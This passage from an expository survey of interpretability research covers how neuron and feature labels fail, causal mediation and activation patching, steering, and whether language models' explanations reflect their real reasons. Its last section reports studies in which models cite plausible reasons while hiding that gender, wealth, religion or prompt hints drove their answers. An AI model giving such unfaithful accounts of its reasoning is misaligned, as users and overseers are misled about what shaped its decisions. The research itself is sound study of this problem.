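where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread over many directions. In their simplified model, a penalty of λ takes λ/2 off every component and reduces anything smaller to zero. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.9. If g is spread over 900 directions, its typical component is about 0.03, well below the cut of 0.1. Their bound then implies that less than 0.3% of g's energy (its squared length) survives. Real training is more complicated, as they acknowledge, but in such a case a better label for the feature would be "wait", and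 no feature would deserve the label "reasoning".

### Units that respond to something missing

Activating examples also don't show which concepts lower a unit's activation. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that *encode an absence*, meaning that adding a concept to the image lowers their activation. A network can form such a unit from a positive connection to one detector and a negative connection to another. For instance, evidence for an Irish setter can include the presence of a setter's snout and the absence of a spaniel's.

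The images that activate such a unit most will show setters but not the spaniel's snout, which would have lowered the activation. A label based on these images will therefore omit half of what the unit does. Contrast images might contain spaniels, but Bouanani and colleagues prompt only for things present in the activating images, so their prompt can't produce the label "no spaniel".

Hesse and colleagues propose looking at the image patches that activate a unit least, as well as those that activate it most. To test whether the least activating patches suppress a unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In the classifier VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the least activating patches. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker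 in a vision transformer.

An older method describes units with logical expressions that can include "not". Patches showing its "not" concepts lowered the activation barely more than random patches did (to 2.51 compared with 2.53 in VGG19). Its "not" means only that the concept doesn't overlap with the unit's active region in the data. This is an association, not evidence that the concept suppresses the unit.

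A model can also use the absence of something as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-cancer model on images in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. They then applied a standard correction that discourages the model from using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. The corrected model recognized 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Extending the correction to absences raised the 17% to 43%, which is still poor.

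### Checking a label against one image

A unit may also activate on an image that doesn't contain the thing it is named after. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, designed a system that tries to explain such cases. It finds the five units most relevant to a classifier's prediction and has GPT-4o name each one from its representative images. GPT-4o then compares the name with the region of the new image that the unit responds to, and chooses one of four categories:

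- *direct recognition*, if the region shows the named thing;
- *feature recognition*, if the region merely shares visual properties with it;
- *co-occurrence recognition*, if the named thing is missing but often appears with what the region shows;
- *misidentification*, if none of these applies.

In one example, a unit named for parallel wooden sticks responded to the French fries beside a cheeseburger. The system classified this as feature recognition, which helps the reader see that the fries are a lookalike. A more general name, such as "parallel rods", might have covered both.

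The co-occurrence category is riskier. Kůr and colleagues' instructions give the example of a "sand" unit that responds to a camel standing on grass. GPT-4o is supposed to conclude that the unit recognized sand, because camels and sand often occur together. But if the unit's representative images show camels in deserts, a simpler explanation is that it detects camels and the "sand" label was wrong from the start. The category turns evidence against the label into a reason to keep it, and nobody changes the image to test which explanation is right.

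To evaluate the system, Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers about explanations of eight images. The volunteers agreed in 78% of their answers that the name described a common pattern in the representative images, and in 65% that the explanation was useful for understanding the prediction. Such ratings measure how plausible an explanation is to people who don't know what the unit responds to.

Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the object named by LINE's label, then measured the unit's activation again. When the volcano or the steam train was removed, the activation of the unit named after it fell to almost zero. The same test could show that the "spider" label is wrong, because removing only the spider should leave a web detector active.

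The editing needed supervision because it sometimes left the object in place or changed something unrelated. Some edited images also had a different resolution, which could lower the activation by itself. Removing another object from the same photograph would show how much of a drop comes from editing, much as Yang and colleagues compare targeted changes in text with harmless ones. Even a clean removal can take an associated feature with it. If the steam disappears along with the train, a steam detector would show the same drop in activation as a train detector.

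## Does a labelled neuron or feature do what its label says?

Removing a steam train from a photograph can show what activates a unit, but not what the network does with the activation. A unit could respond only to steam trains, and so be labeled correctly, yet have no effect on the classifier's output because no later part of the network uses it. An auditor who sees that a neuron labeled "gender" is active on a job application may conclude that gender affected the decision. An engineer may try to remove a bias by switching the neuron off. Both assume that the neuron affects the output, but a label based on activating examples gives no evidence of that.

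### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe that detects gender in a model's activations shows only that the information is present. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, point out that it may be there by coincidence, or because it shares a cause with something the model does use. To find out which parts of a model use gender information, they adapted *causal mediation analysis*. In an example they take from Pearl, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug acts on the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug and a neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

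They measure bias by dividing the probability that the model continues a prompt with "he" by the probability that it continues with "she". In GPT-2, an early family of language models from OpenAI, this ratio was 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and 13.1 after "The man said that".

Write y(p, q) for the ratio when the model reads prompt p while the researchers hold one neuron at the value it has on prompt q. Then

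total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues average these effects over many prompts. In the table below, the first two ratios are their measurements and the last two are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Prompt | Neuron's value comes from | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
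|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | nurse | 0.14 | |
| The man said that | man | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
| The man said that | nurse | 11.9 | direct: 84 |
| The nurse said that | man | 1.4 | indirect: 9 |

This imaginary neuron carries about a tenth of the total effect, and the rest passes through other parts of the model. If the last ratio had stayed at 0.14, the indirect effect would be zero, even if the neuron's value distinguished "nurse" from "man" perfectly. The neuron would then contain gender information, but we would have no evidence from this prompt that the model uses it there.

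The direct and indirect effects add up to roughly the total here. They don't have to in a network, where one component's effect can depend on the state of another. Vig and colleagues were therefore surprised to find that they roughly did for the *attention heads* with the largest indirect effects. (Attention heads are components that move information from one word to another.)

They studied attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. On prompts like the one about the nurse, intervening on 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. Most of these neurons were in the layer that represents individual words and the layer after it. The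 total effect on these prompts was 112 in the trained model and 0.1 in a copy with random weights, so nearly all of it came from training.

A large indirect effect doesn't justify the label "gender bias". Suppose a model had no bias about nurses and gave a ratio of 1. "The man said that" should still make "he" much more likely than "she", because of what "man" means. If that prompt gave a ratio of 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1 even without the bias. Some of the neurons found this way may therefore carry ordinary grammatical gender, and switching them off could damage the model's grammar.

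### Copying a value from one run to another

The last row of the table is an example of an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the value of one component.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's value with the stored one.
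3. Compare the output with the one that the label implies. If the component carries the location of the landmark, the answer should change from "Rome" to "Paris".

The test is demanding because the label has to predict a particular new answer. Damaging a component may also change the output but is unlikely to produce "Paris".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a similar test on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified Texas first, as a person probably would, or it could have memorized the answer.

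The researchers built a more interpretable replacement for the model, in which 30 million learned features stand in for its neurons. They grouped the features active on the prompt under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", then tested these labels on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave words that weren't capitals. Finally, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as it should if the "Texas" features carry the name of the state.

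This was a looser test than a strict interchange intervention. The researchers pushed the suppressed features below zero instead of copying their values from the other run, and they chose how strongly to activate the replacements. Some places that aren't American states needed stronger activation. But they fixed their labels before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

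Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the "Texas" features, so these features mediate only part of the effect of the word "Dallas" on the answer. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they present their cases as selected successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that a feature label can pass a causal test in a commercial model, but it doesn't show how many labels would.

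### An audit of the best-rated neuron labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early, larger-scale test. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and had scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, whose labels all scored at least 0.8.

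They first tested what activates the neurons. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each of them in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the label. They reported two measures:

- *Precision* was 0.64. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the test phrases that fit their labels.
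- *Recall* was 0.50. On average, half of the test phrases that activated the neurons fit the labels.

A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 but not on 2003. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. If a neuron activated strongly on years and very weakly on many other words, the label "years" would have had low recall, although it might still be useful.

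#### How a good score can hide a bad label

The score came from only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, so a test that used the two years equally often would give the label a precision of 0.50.

The ten passages will probably not reveal this. The five strongest ones all contain "2000", and only a random passage can contain "2001". If a share n of all passages mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

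1 − (1 − n)^5 ≈ 5n

When n is 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5%, so the wrong label can get a perfect score in the other 99.5% of cases. The mistaken "coffee" label would usually pass such a test in the same way.

Within the sample, labels with higher scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1), so a user can't rely on the score to choose among the most highly rated labels. This may not hold for labels with much lower scores, because all the scores in the sample were between 0.8 and 1.

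Some labels were also too vague to test without first deciding what they meant. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. "Pizza and related food items" is similarly vague, and more than 30% of all the labels contained the phrase "related to".

#### Did the labeled neurons affect the output?

Huang and colleagues then used interchange interventions to test labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered 27% of the labels. Each concept needed a task whose answer depends on it. For locations, the model had to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". For verbs, it had to put "play" into the past tense.

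In each layer, the researchers ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had given them a label about the concept. They copied the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on from one prompt to another, and measured how often the answer changed as predicted. For comparison, they also chose neurons at random and by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test prompts.

Choosing which neurons to edit by their labels had about as much effect as choosing them at random. The only exception was neurons labelled for numbers, and even there the labels did far worse than choosing by activation.

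The neurons as a group did matter. Copying all the neurons in a layer changed the answers on every task, most clearly in the first layer. There, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So correlation could find neurons that the model used when researchers measured it on suitable prompts. The written labels had lost much of that information. (Choosing by activation also had an advantage, because it used the same prompts as the test.)

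Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer. This limits what the audit can show about any one label. If a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, each may contribute, but too little to change an answer by itself. A failed test also covers only one task, and the neuron might have an effect in another. Still, someone who reads "locations" next to a neuron would probably expect it to matter for naming a capital.

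### Labels based on what a unit promotes

If labels based on activating text say little about effects, one remedy is to look at the effects when writing the label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the feature that links business competition with war, compared three sources of labels for about 12,000 neurons and features in four models. In each case, a language model wrote the label from a different kind of evidence:

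- *Activating text*: passages in which the unit is most active.
- *Vocabulary projection*: the tokens that the unit's direction most promotes or suppresses. The researchers find them by multiplying the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token.
- *Token change*: the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the unit on 32 random prompts.

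Only token change involves an intervention. Vocabulary projection takes less compute because it needs only a single matrix multiplication, but it leaves out what later layers do with the unit's activation.

The researchers tested the labels in two ways. For the *input test*, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the *output test*, they amplified the unit while the model containing it continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen units. A judge, also a language model, had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

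Labels from activating text usually did better on the input test, and labels from the two output-based methods did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined the sources were best overall. For Gemma 2, they improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. However, a more elaborate version of the activating-text method, which generated several labels and kept the one that best predicted the activations, did slightly better than the combined labels on the input test.

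Combining sources helped because their labels often described different things. The researchers compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, for features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41% of the pairs, the activating-text and projection labels were similar. In 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with business and war. In another 23%, the projection label was more general than the activating-text label, and in 13% the two had no clear relation.

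How the labels were combined also mattered. Giving the labeling model all the raw evidence at once usually worked better on the input test, while joining the finished labels worked better on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a longer description makes it easier to write at least one sentence that activates the unit. If so, the improvement on the input test may come partly from covering more possibilities rather than identifying the right one.

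Both tests are fairly lenient. The label "coffee" would pass the input test for the feature that responds to the token "coff", because sentences about coffee would activate it more than other sentences would. Choosing among three sets of texts is also easy if the two random units promote unrelated subjects. Even so, the best labels passed the output test for only about 66% of features in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its result). For units in the *MLP layers*, which contain the neurons, the best rate was 45% to 50%.

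Output-based labels succeeded in one test that didn't depend on a judge. Some sparse autoencoder features seem "dead" because no text in the reference collection activates them, so nobody can label them from examples. The researchers used the output-based labels and token lists to write up to 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features. In the residual stream, 62% of these features activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with 9.1% in the MLP layers. What a feature promotes can therefore hint at what activates it, though with so many prompts per feature, some of the successes may be luck.

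### The same feature at different strengths

Researchers often check a label by steering with the feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this can miss part of what the feature does. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

h′ = h + c·w

Here h is the original activations, w is the direction scaled to length 1, and c is the strength. A positive c amplifies the feature, and a negative c suppresses it. Their *steering grid* has a column for each strength and a row for each thing they steer with: one feature, several features together, or a random direction.

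The clearest case is a feature in Gemma 2 labelled "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison". Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to three questions about its interests contained a disclaimer such as "as an AI". Steering the feature at a strength of −200, about a quarter of the typical length of the activations, lowered this to 61.1%. It also made the model use "we" instead of "I" in all 36 answers, compared with 5.6% of answers without steering. The steered text was as varied as usual, and 88.9% of the steered answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied wording.

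The researchers conclude that the label describes one range of the feature's behaviour and not its causal role. The results support a milder conclusion, that the label is incomplete but not simply wrong. Suppressing the feature made disclaimers less common, as the label predicts, and most of the steered answers contained both a disclaimer and the "we" voice. Subtracting a fixed amount may also have pushed the activations past the point where the feature is absent, which ordinary text would not do.

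A related feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, contradicted its label more directly. It was also labelled "AI self-disclaimer", but amplifying it to +500 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%. The model began to write about contemplation and the nature of thought, but most of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of 96 answers passed the check for repetition and variety, down from 89 of 96 without steering. The usual detector for broken text, which looks for very short answers and simple loops, flagged none of the steered answers.

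Two other Qwen features show why this check matters. Amplifying one labelled "humans creating art" made words such as "consciousness" and "meaning" steadily more frequent, apart from a small drop at the highest strength. Amplifying another, labelled "metaphysical questions", made these words much rarer at the highest strength, but 88.9% of the outputs there were loops or jumbled words, so the drop is not good evidence of a change in behaviour.

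Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for similar switches. The screen flagged one candidate, which they rejected after reading its outputs. This doesn't mean such switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style, and the screen's rule would also have missed the disclaimer feature. So the evidence is one clean case in one small model, with no estimate of how many labels have the same problem.

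#### Steering with several features and with random directions

The other rows of the grid test whether features have a joint function that their separate labels don't mention. The researchers suppressed three features in Qwen, labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". When they suppressed any one of them at −500, the model could still write a tomato soup recipe. When they suppressed all three together, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes instead of ingredients, an effect that none of the labels suggests.

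Any change of this size to the activations might have produced the codes, so the researchers also tested 50 random directions, scaled to distort the activations by about the same amount. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs when the three features were suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. When the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features, none of the 360 outputs contained the codes, though many of those outputs were damaged in other ways.

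In Gemma, the damage to ordinary tasks was 58.3% for joint steering and 1.7% for random directions, so the size of the intervention doesn't explain the damage. But in Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing a single feature by an equivalent amount did about as much damage as suppressing three, so the results don't establish that the three features always work as a group. The random directions also tested a different claim from the one about the "we" voice, so they don't show how specific that voice is to the disclaimer feature.

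### When the intervention misleads

An intervention can fail to show an effect that the unit normally has. For example, when researchers remove one component, others that are normally inactive can take over its function, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) mention in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, citing work by McGrath and colleagues. The output then hardly changes, and a correct label looks wrong.

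Intervening in the wrong place can also make a feature seem to do nothing. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose the rhyming word for a line of verse before writing the line. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", the rhyme changed only if they did this at the line break, where the model formed its plan.

The opposite error, finding an effect that the unit doesn't normally have, is harder to recognize. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate it with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x and computes three internal values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it always returns x. The first value varies with the input but has no connection to the output, the second is connected to the output but is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

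Suppose the network is processing the number 1, and a researcher copies in only the third value from a run on the number 5. The values become (1, 0, 5), and the network outputs 5, as expected.

The researcher could also copy along a direction that combines the first two values equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4 in the first value and by 0 in the second, so copying along this direction adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. An interchange intervention would therefore fully support the label "the input number" for this direction, although the second value is 0 in every ordinary run and the output does not depend on the first. No real input produces (3, 2, 1), even though all the copied information came from a real run.

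#### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the small version of GPT-2. Given a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly adds "Mary". Earlier work had shown that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. An MLP layer between these two groups of heads seemed to contribute little.

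The researchers used optimization to search for one direction that carries the signal in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream. They then replaced the value along each direction with its value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. In the table, a drop of 100% means the model no longer preferred the correct name on average, and a larger drop means it preferred the wrong one.

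| What the researchers copied | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

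The *disconnected part* of the MLP direction is the part that cannot affect the layer's output. Removing it should make no difference if the direction is a sound explanation, but it removed most of the effect. Copying the whole layer had no useful effect at all. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. (Its disconnected part is harder to define, so the researchers used the part that three of the later heads don't read.)

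Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one. Training cannot have put the name-position signal into random weights, so finding such a direction is weak evidence that a layer uses the signal.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of the optimization method, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. One of their objections is that the removal check also rejects sound directions. They apply the check to the small network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the number. After they remove the disconnected part, copying from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct explanation.

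This calculation depends on the length of the direction. What remains of the direction has a length of about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues use it at that length, which moves the activations a fifth of the way. Makelov and colleagues scale their directions to length 1. Repeating the calculation with and without this scaling for both directions gives the following outputs.

| Direction in the small network | Full direction | Remaining part, own length | Remaining part, scaled to length 1 |
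|---|---|---|---|
| Third value (sound) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second combined (misleading) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With scaling, the check accepts the sound direction, contrary to the objection, but also accepts the misleading one. Without scaling, it rates the misleading direction slightly higher. So the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that having a disconnected part doesn't by itself make a direction an illusion. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the three internal values turns the misleading direction into the sound one. They argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

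The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 numbers differently. Wu and colleagues think that changing 4.2% of the answers means the search found nothing, so there was no illusion to explain. They add that the preference measure can be misleading. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure drops by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a task like this one, so a component that consistently removes almost half of the preference would be important even if it rarely changed the answer alone.

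A third objection concerns an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed where GPT-2 XL located a landmark. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts, so it reveals little about how the model stores locations. This criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names, objects and sentence patterns for testing.

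The dispute may have narrowed since then. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as a co-author of the original paper too. The groups' measurements were also close from the start. Wu and colleagues' own search changed 70% of the answers when run on the residual stream and 4% when run on the MLP layer. On either interpretation, the MLP direction shouldn't be labelled "name position", although copying it pushed the model towards the predicted answer. The simplest reason to doubt that label is that copying the whole layer didn't have the same effect.

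## Do language models give plausible reasons in place of the real ones?

A language model can also explain its own answer, without anyone labeling its units. People do the same when asked why they rented a flat or disliked a colleague, and psychologists have long disagreed about whether such answers describe what went on in their minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people usually work out what would plausibly cause such a judgment and report that, rather than looking back at how they reached it. In their view, these reports are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

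### People explaining their own judgments

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file included each of four details: that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the participants expected to meet her. The participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then reported how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating.

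The real effect of a detail is the difference between the average ratings with and without it. A second group, the observers, never saw the file. The researchers asked them how each detail would influence such a judgment.

| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
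| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but observers were just as accurate (0.98). For the other ratings, participants' reports showed little correlation with the real effects but still closely resembled the observers' guesses. We would expect this if both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what makes a person seem likeable or clever. The low correlations are imprecise, though, because they were based on only five details.

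Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the theory was unfalsifiable as stated and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed this experiment and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that the data didn't hold up after accounting for *demand characteristics*, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects.

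The design also made the task hard because each participant saw only one version of the file. She couldn't compare her reactions to the same applicant with and without the coffee spill. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm mocks the conclusion that people who can't name the manipulated variable don't understand their own behaviour.

Later evidence is more favorable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size and traffic, and then report how much weight they had given each one. In two studies, the reported weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights that best explained the choices. For choices between films, the average was 0.57. Participants' reports were also more accurate than those of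 observers who had seen all their choices, which common beliefs about what people value wouldn't alone explain.

The two sets of results are compatible because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people knew they were comparing, while Nisbett and Wilson also looked at influences that nobody would think to list. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this doesn't discredit introspection, because position was a cause of the decision process and not part of it. That may successfully defend introspection, but someone who wants to know what changes a decision still has to find out about the effect of position.

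### Two candidates for a nursing job

Turpin and colleagues (2023) were among the first to show clearly that a language model can explain an answer with something other than what produced it. As *Walk the Talk?* recounts, they adapted ambiguous questions that ask a model to choose between two people and can reveal social stereotypes. They added weak evidence about each person, such as what the person was doing or saying, that could make either choice seem slightly more plausible. Models could then choose by stereotype and cite the added evidence as their reason. Turpin and colleagues also put hints into prompts, and the models often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

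*Walk the Talk?* (2025), by Katie Matton and colleagues, gives figures for an example modelled on this work. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with different but comparable strengths was more qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

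The model's explanations mentioned traits or skills in more than 80% of cases for both versions, and never mentioned gender. They also often mentioned age. In one explanation for the second version, the model wrote that a 54-year-old probably had more life and work experience. But the older candidate had the same advantage in the first version, when the model usually rejected him. Age couldn't explain why the preference moved from one candidate to the other, so it was a stereotyped reason here.

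A comparison like this avoids the difficulty that Nisbett and Bellows's participants faced. Researchers can show the same model both versions as many times as they like if they start a fresh conversation for each question.

### Comparing effects with mentions

Matton and colleagues turned the comparison into a general measure. Another language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under study answers each version 50 times, explaining its answer each time. The researchers then calculate two numbers for each concept.

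The *causal effect* is how far the answers shift when the concept changes. If P(y) is the probability of answer y after the change and Q(y) is its probability before, the size of the shift is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. They average this over the possible changes. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations, across the original and changed questions, that present the concept as an influence. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the two numbers over all the concepts in the question. It is high when the model mentions the influential concepts often and the others rarely.

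Suppose a model chooses applicant A over applicant B in 80% of its answers. Swapping the applicants' genders lowers this to 20%, so the causal effect of gender is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.83. Changing their experience or the weekday they applied makes no difference, so the causal effects of gender, experience and weekday are (0.83, 0, 0). If the model always mentions experience and never the other two, the mention rates are (0, 1, 0), and their correlation with the causal effects is −0.5.

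This explanation contains two errors, an *omitted cause* (gender) and a *false cause* (experience). The table shows what happens when only one occurs, assuming every influential concept has an effect of 0.83.

| Concepts that affect the answer | Concepts the model mentions | Error | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Experience | Omitted cause and false cause | −0.5 |
| Gender, experience | Experience | Omitted cause | 0.5 |
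| Gender | Gender, experience | False cause | 0.5 |
| Gender | Gender | None | 1 |

Either error alone gives the same score, although an employer would probably worry much more about the hidden effect of gender than about an irrelevant remark about experience. The score also depends on which concepts are on the list. The first row would score −1 without the weekday, and −0.1 with eight more irrelevant concepts that the model never mentions.

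#### Social bias

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 of Turpin and colleagues' questions about pairs of people. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the scores aren't good evidence that the older model was more faithful. The pattern of errors is more informative, because both OpenAI models consistently mentioned what the people were doing and left out their social identity, whether or not either had affected the answer.

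One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is generally incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 but never appeared in the explanations, which always mentioned the men's tasks even though these had an effect of only 0.03. This is close to the first row of the table, and the faithfulness score was −0.34. For GPT-3.5, the tasks had a larger effect (0.37), so the score was 0.72 even though the explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28.

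The explanations also left out influences other than prejudice. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the OpenAI models explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, these two models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The situation was at least as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't explain the change. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the models cautious about questions that mention social groups. GPT-4o showed this pattern more often, while GPT-3.5, which had the higher score, more often left out the influence of social bias, arguably a more harmful omission.

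#### Medical questions

On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, has low blood pressure, refuses food and denies being underweight. Claude's answers depended most on the statement that she was alert and oriented when she arrived at hospital (an effect of 0.32), but its explanations never mentioned this. The explanations nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10).

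A doctor reading these explanations would probably find nothing odd, since vital signs and refusal of treatment are sensible things to consider. Here the researchers only removed information from the questions, because they couldn't easily judge what a changed clinical value would imply. They also acknowledge that the model editing the questions makes some mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

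### Looking for influences that nobody listed

The religion example from the loan applications came from a broader search by Arcuschin and colleagues. They had a language model read a few applications and suggest factors that might affect a decision. For each factor, they made pairs of applications that differed in it, and they tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They reported a factor as unmentioned if it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of such cases.

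In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates without saying so, typically by about 3 to 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't ask for any language. These effects are much smaller than the 44-point change in the nursing example, but they come from large samples of fairly ordinary applications rather than questions built to provoke a bias.

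A model can mention a factor but wrongly deny that it had any effect. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast brought up applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it sometimes called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues counted such a dismissal as a mention, so they dropped the factor from their list even if it had changed the decision. Their check would also miss a model that cites a trait associated with a group instead of the group itself.

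### Reasons written before the answer and after it

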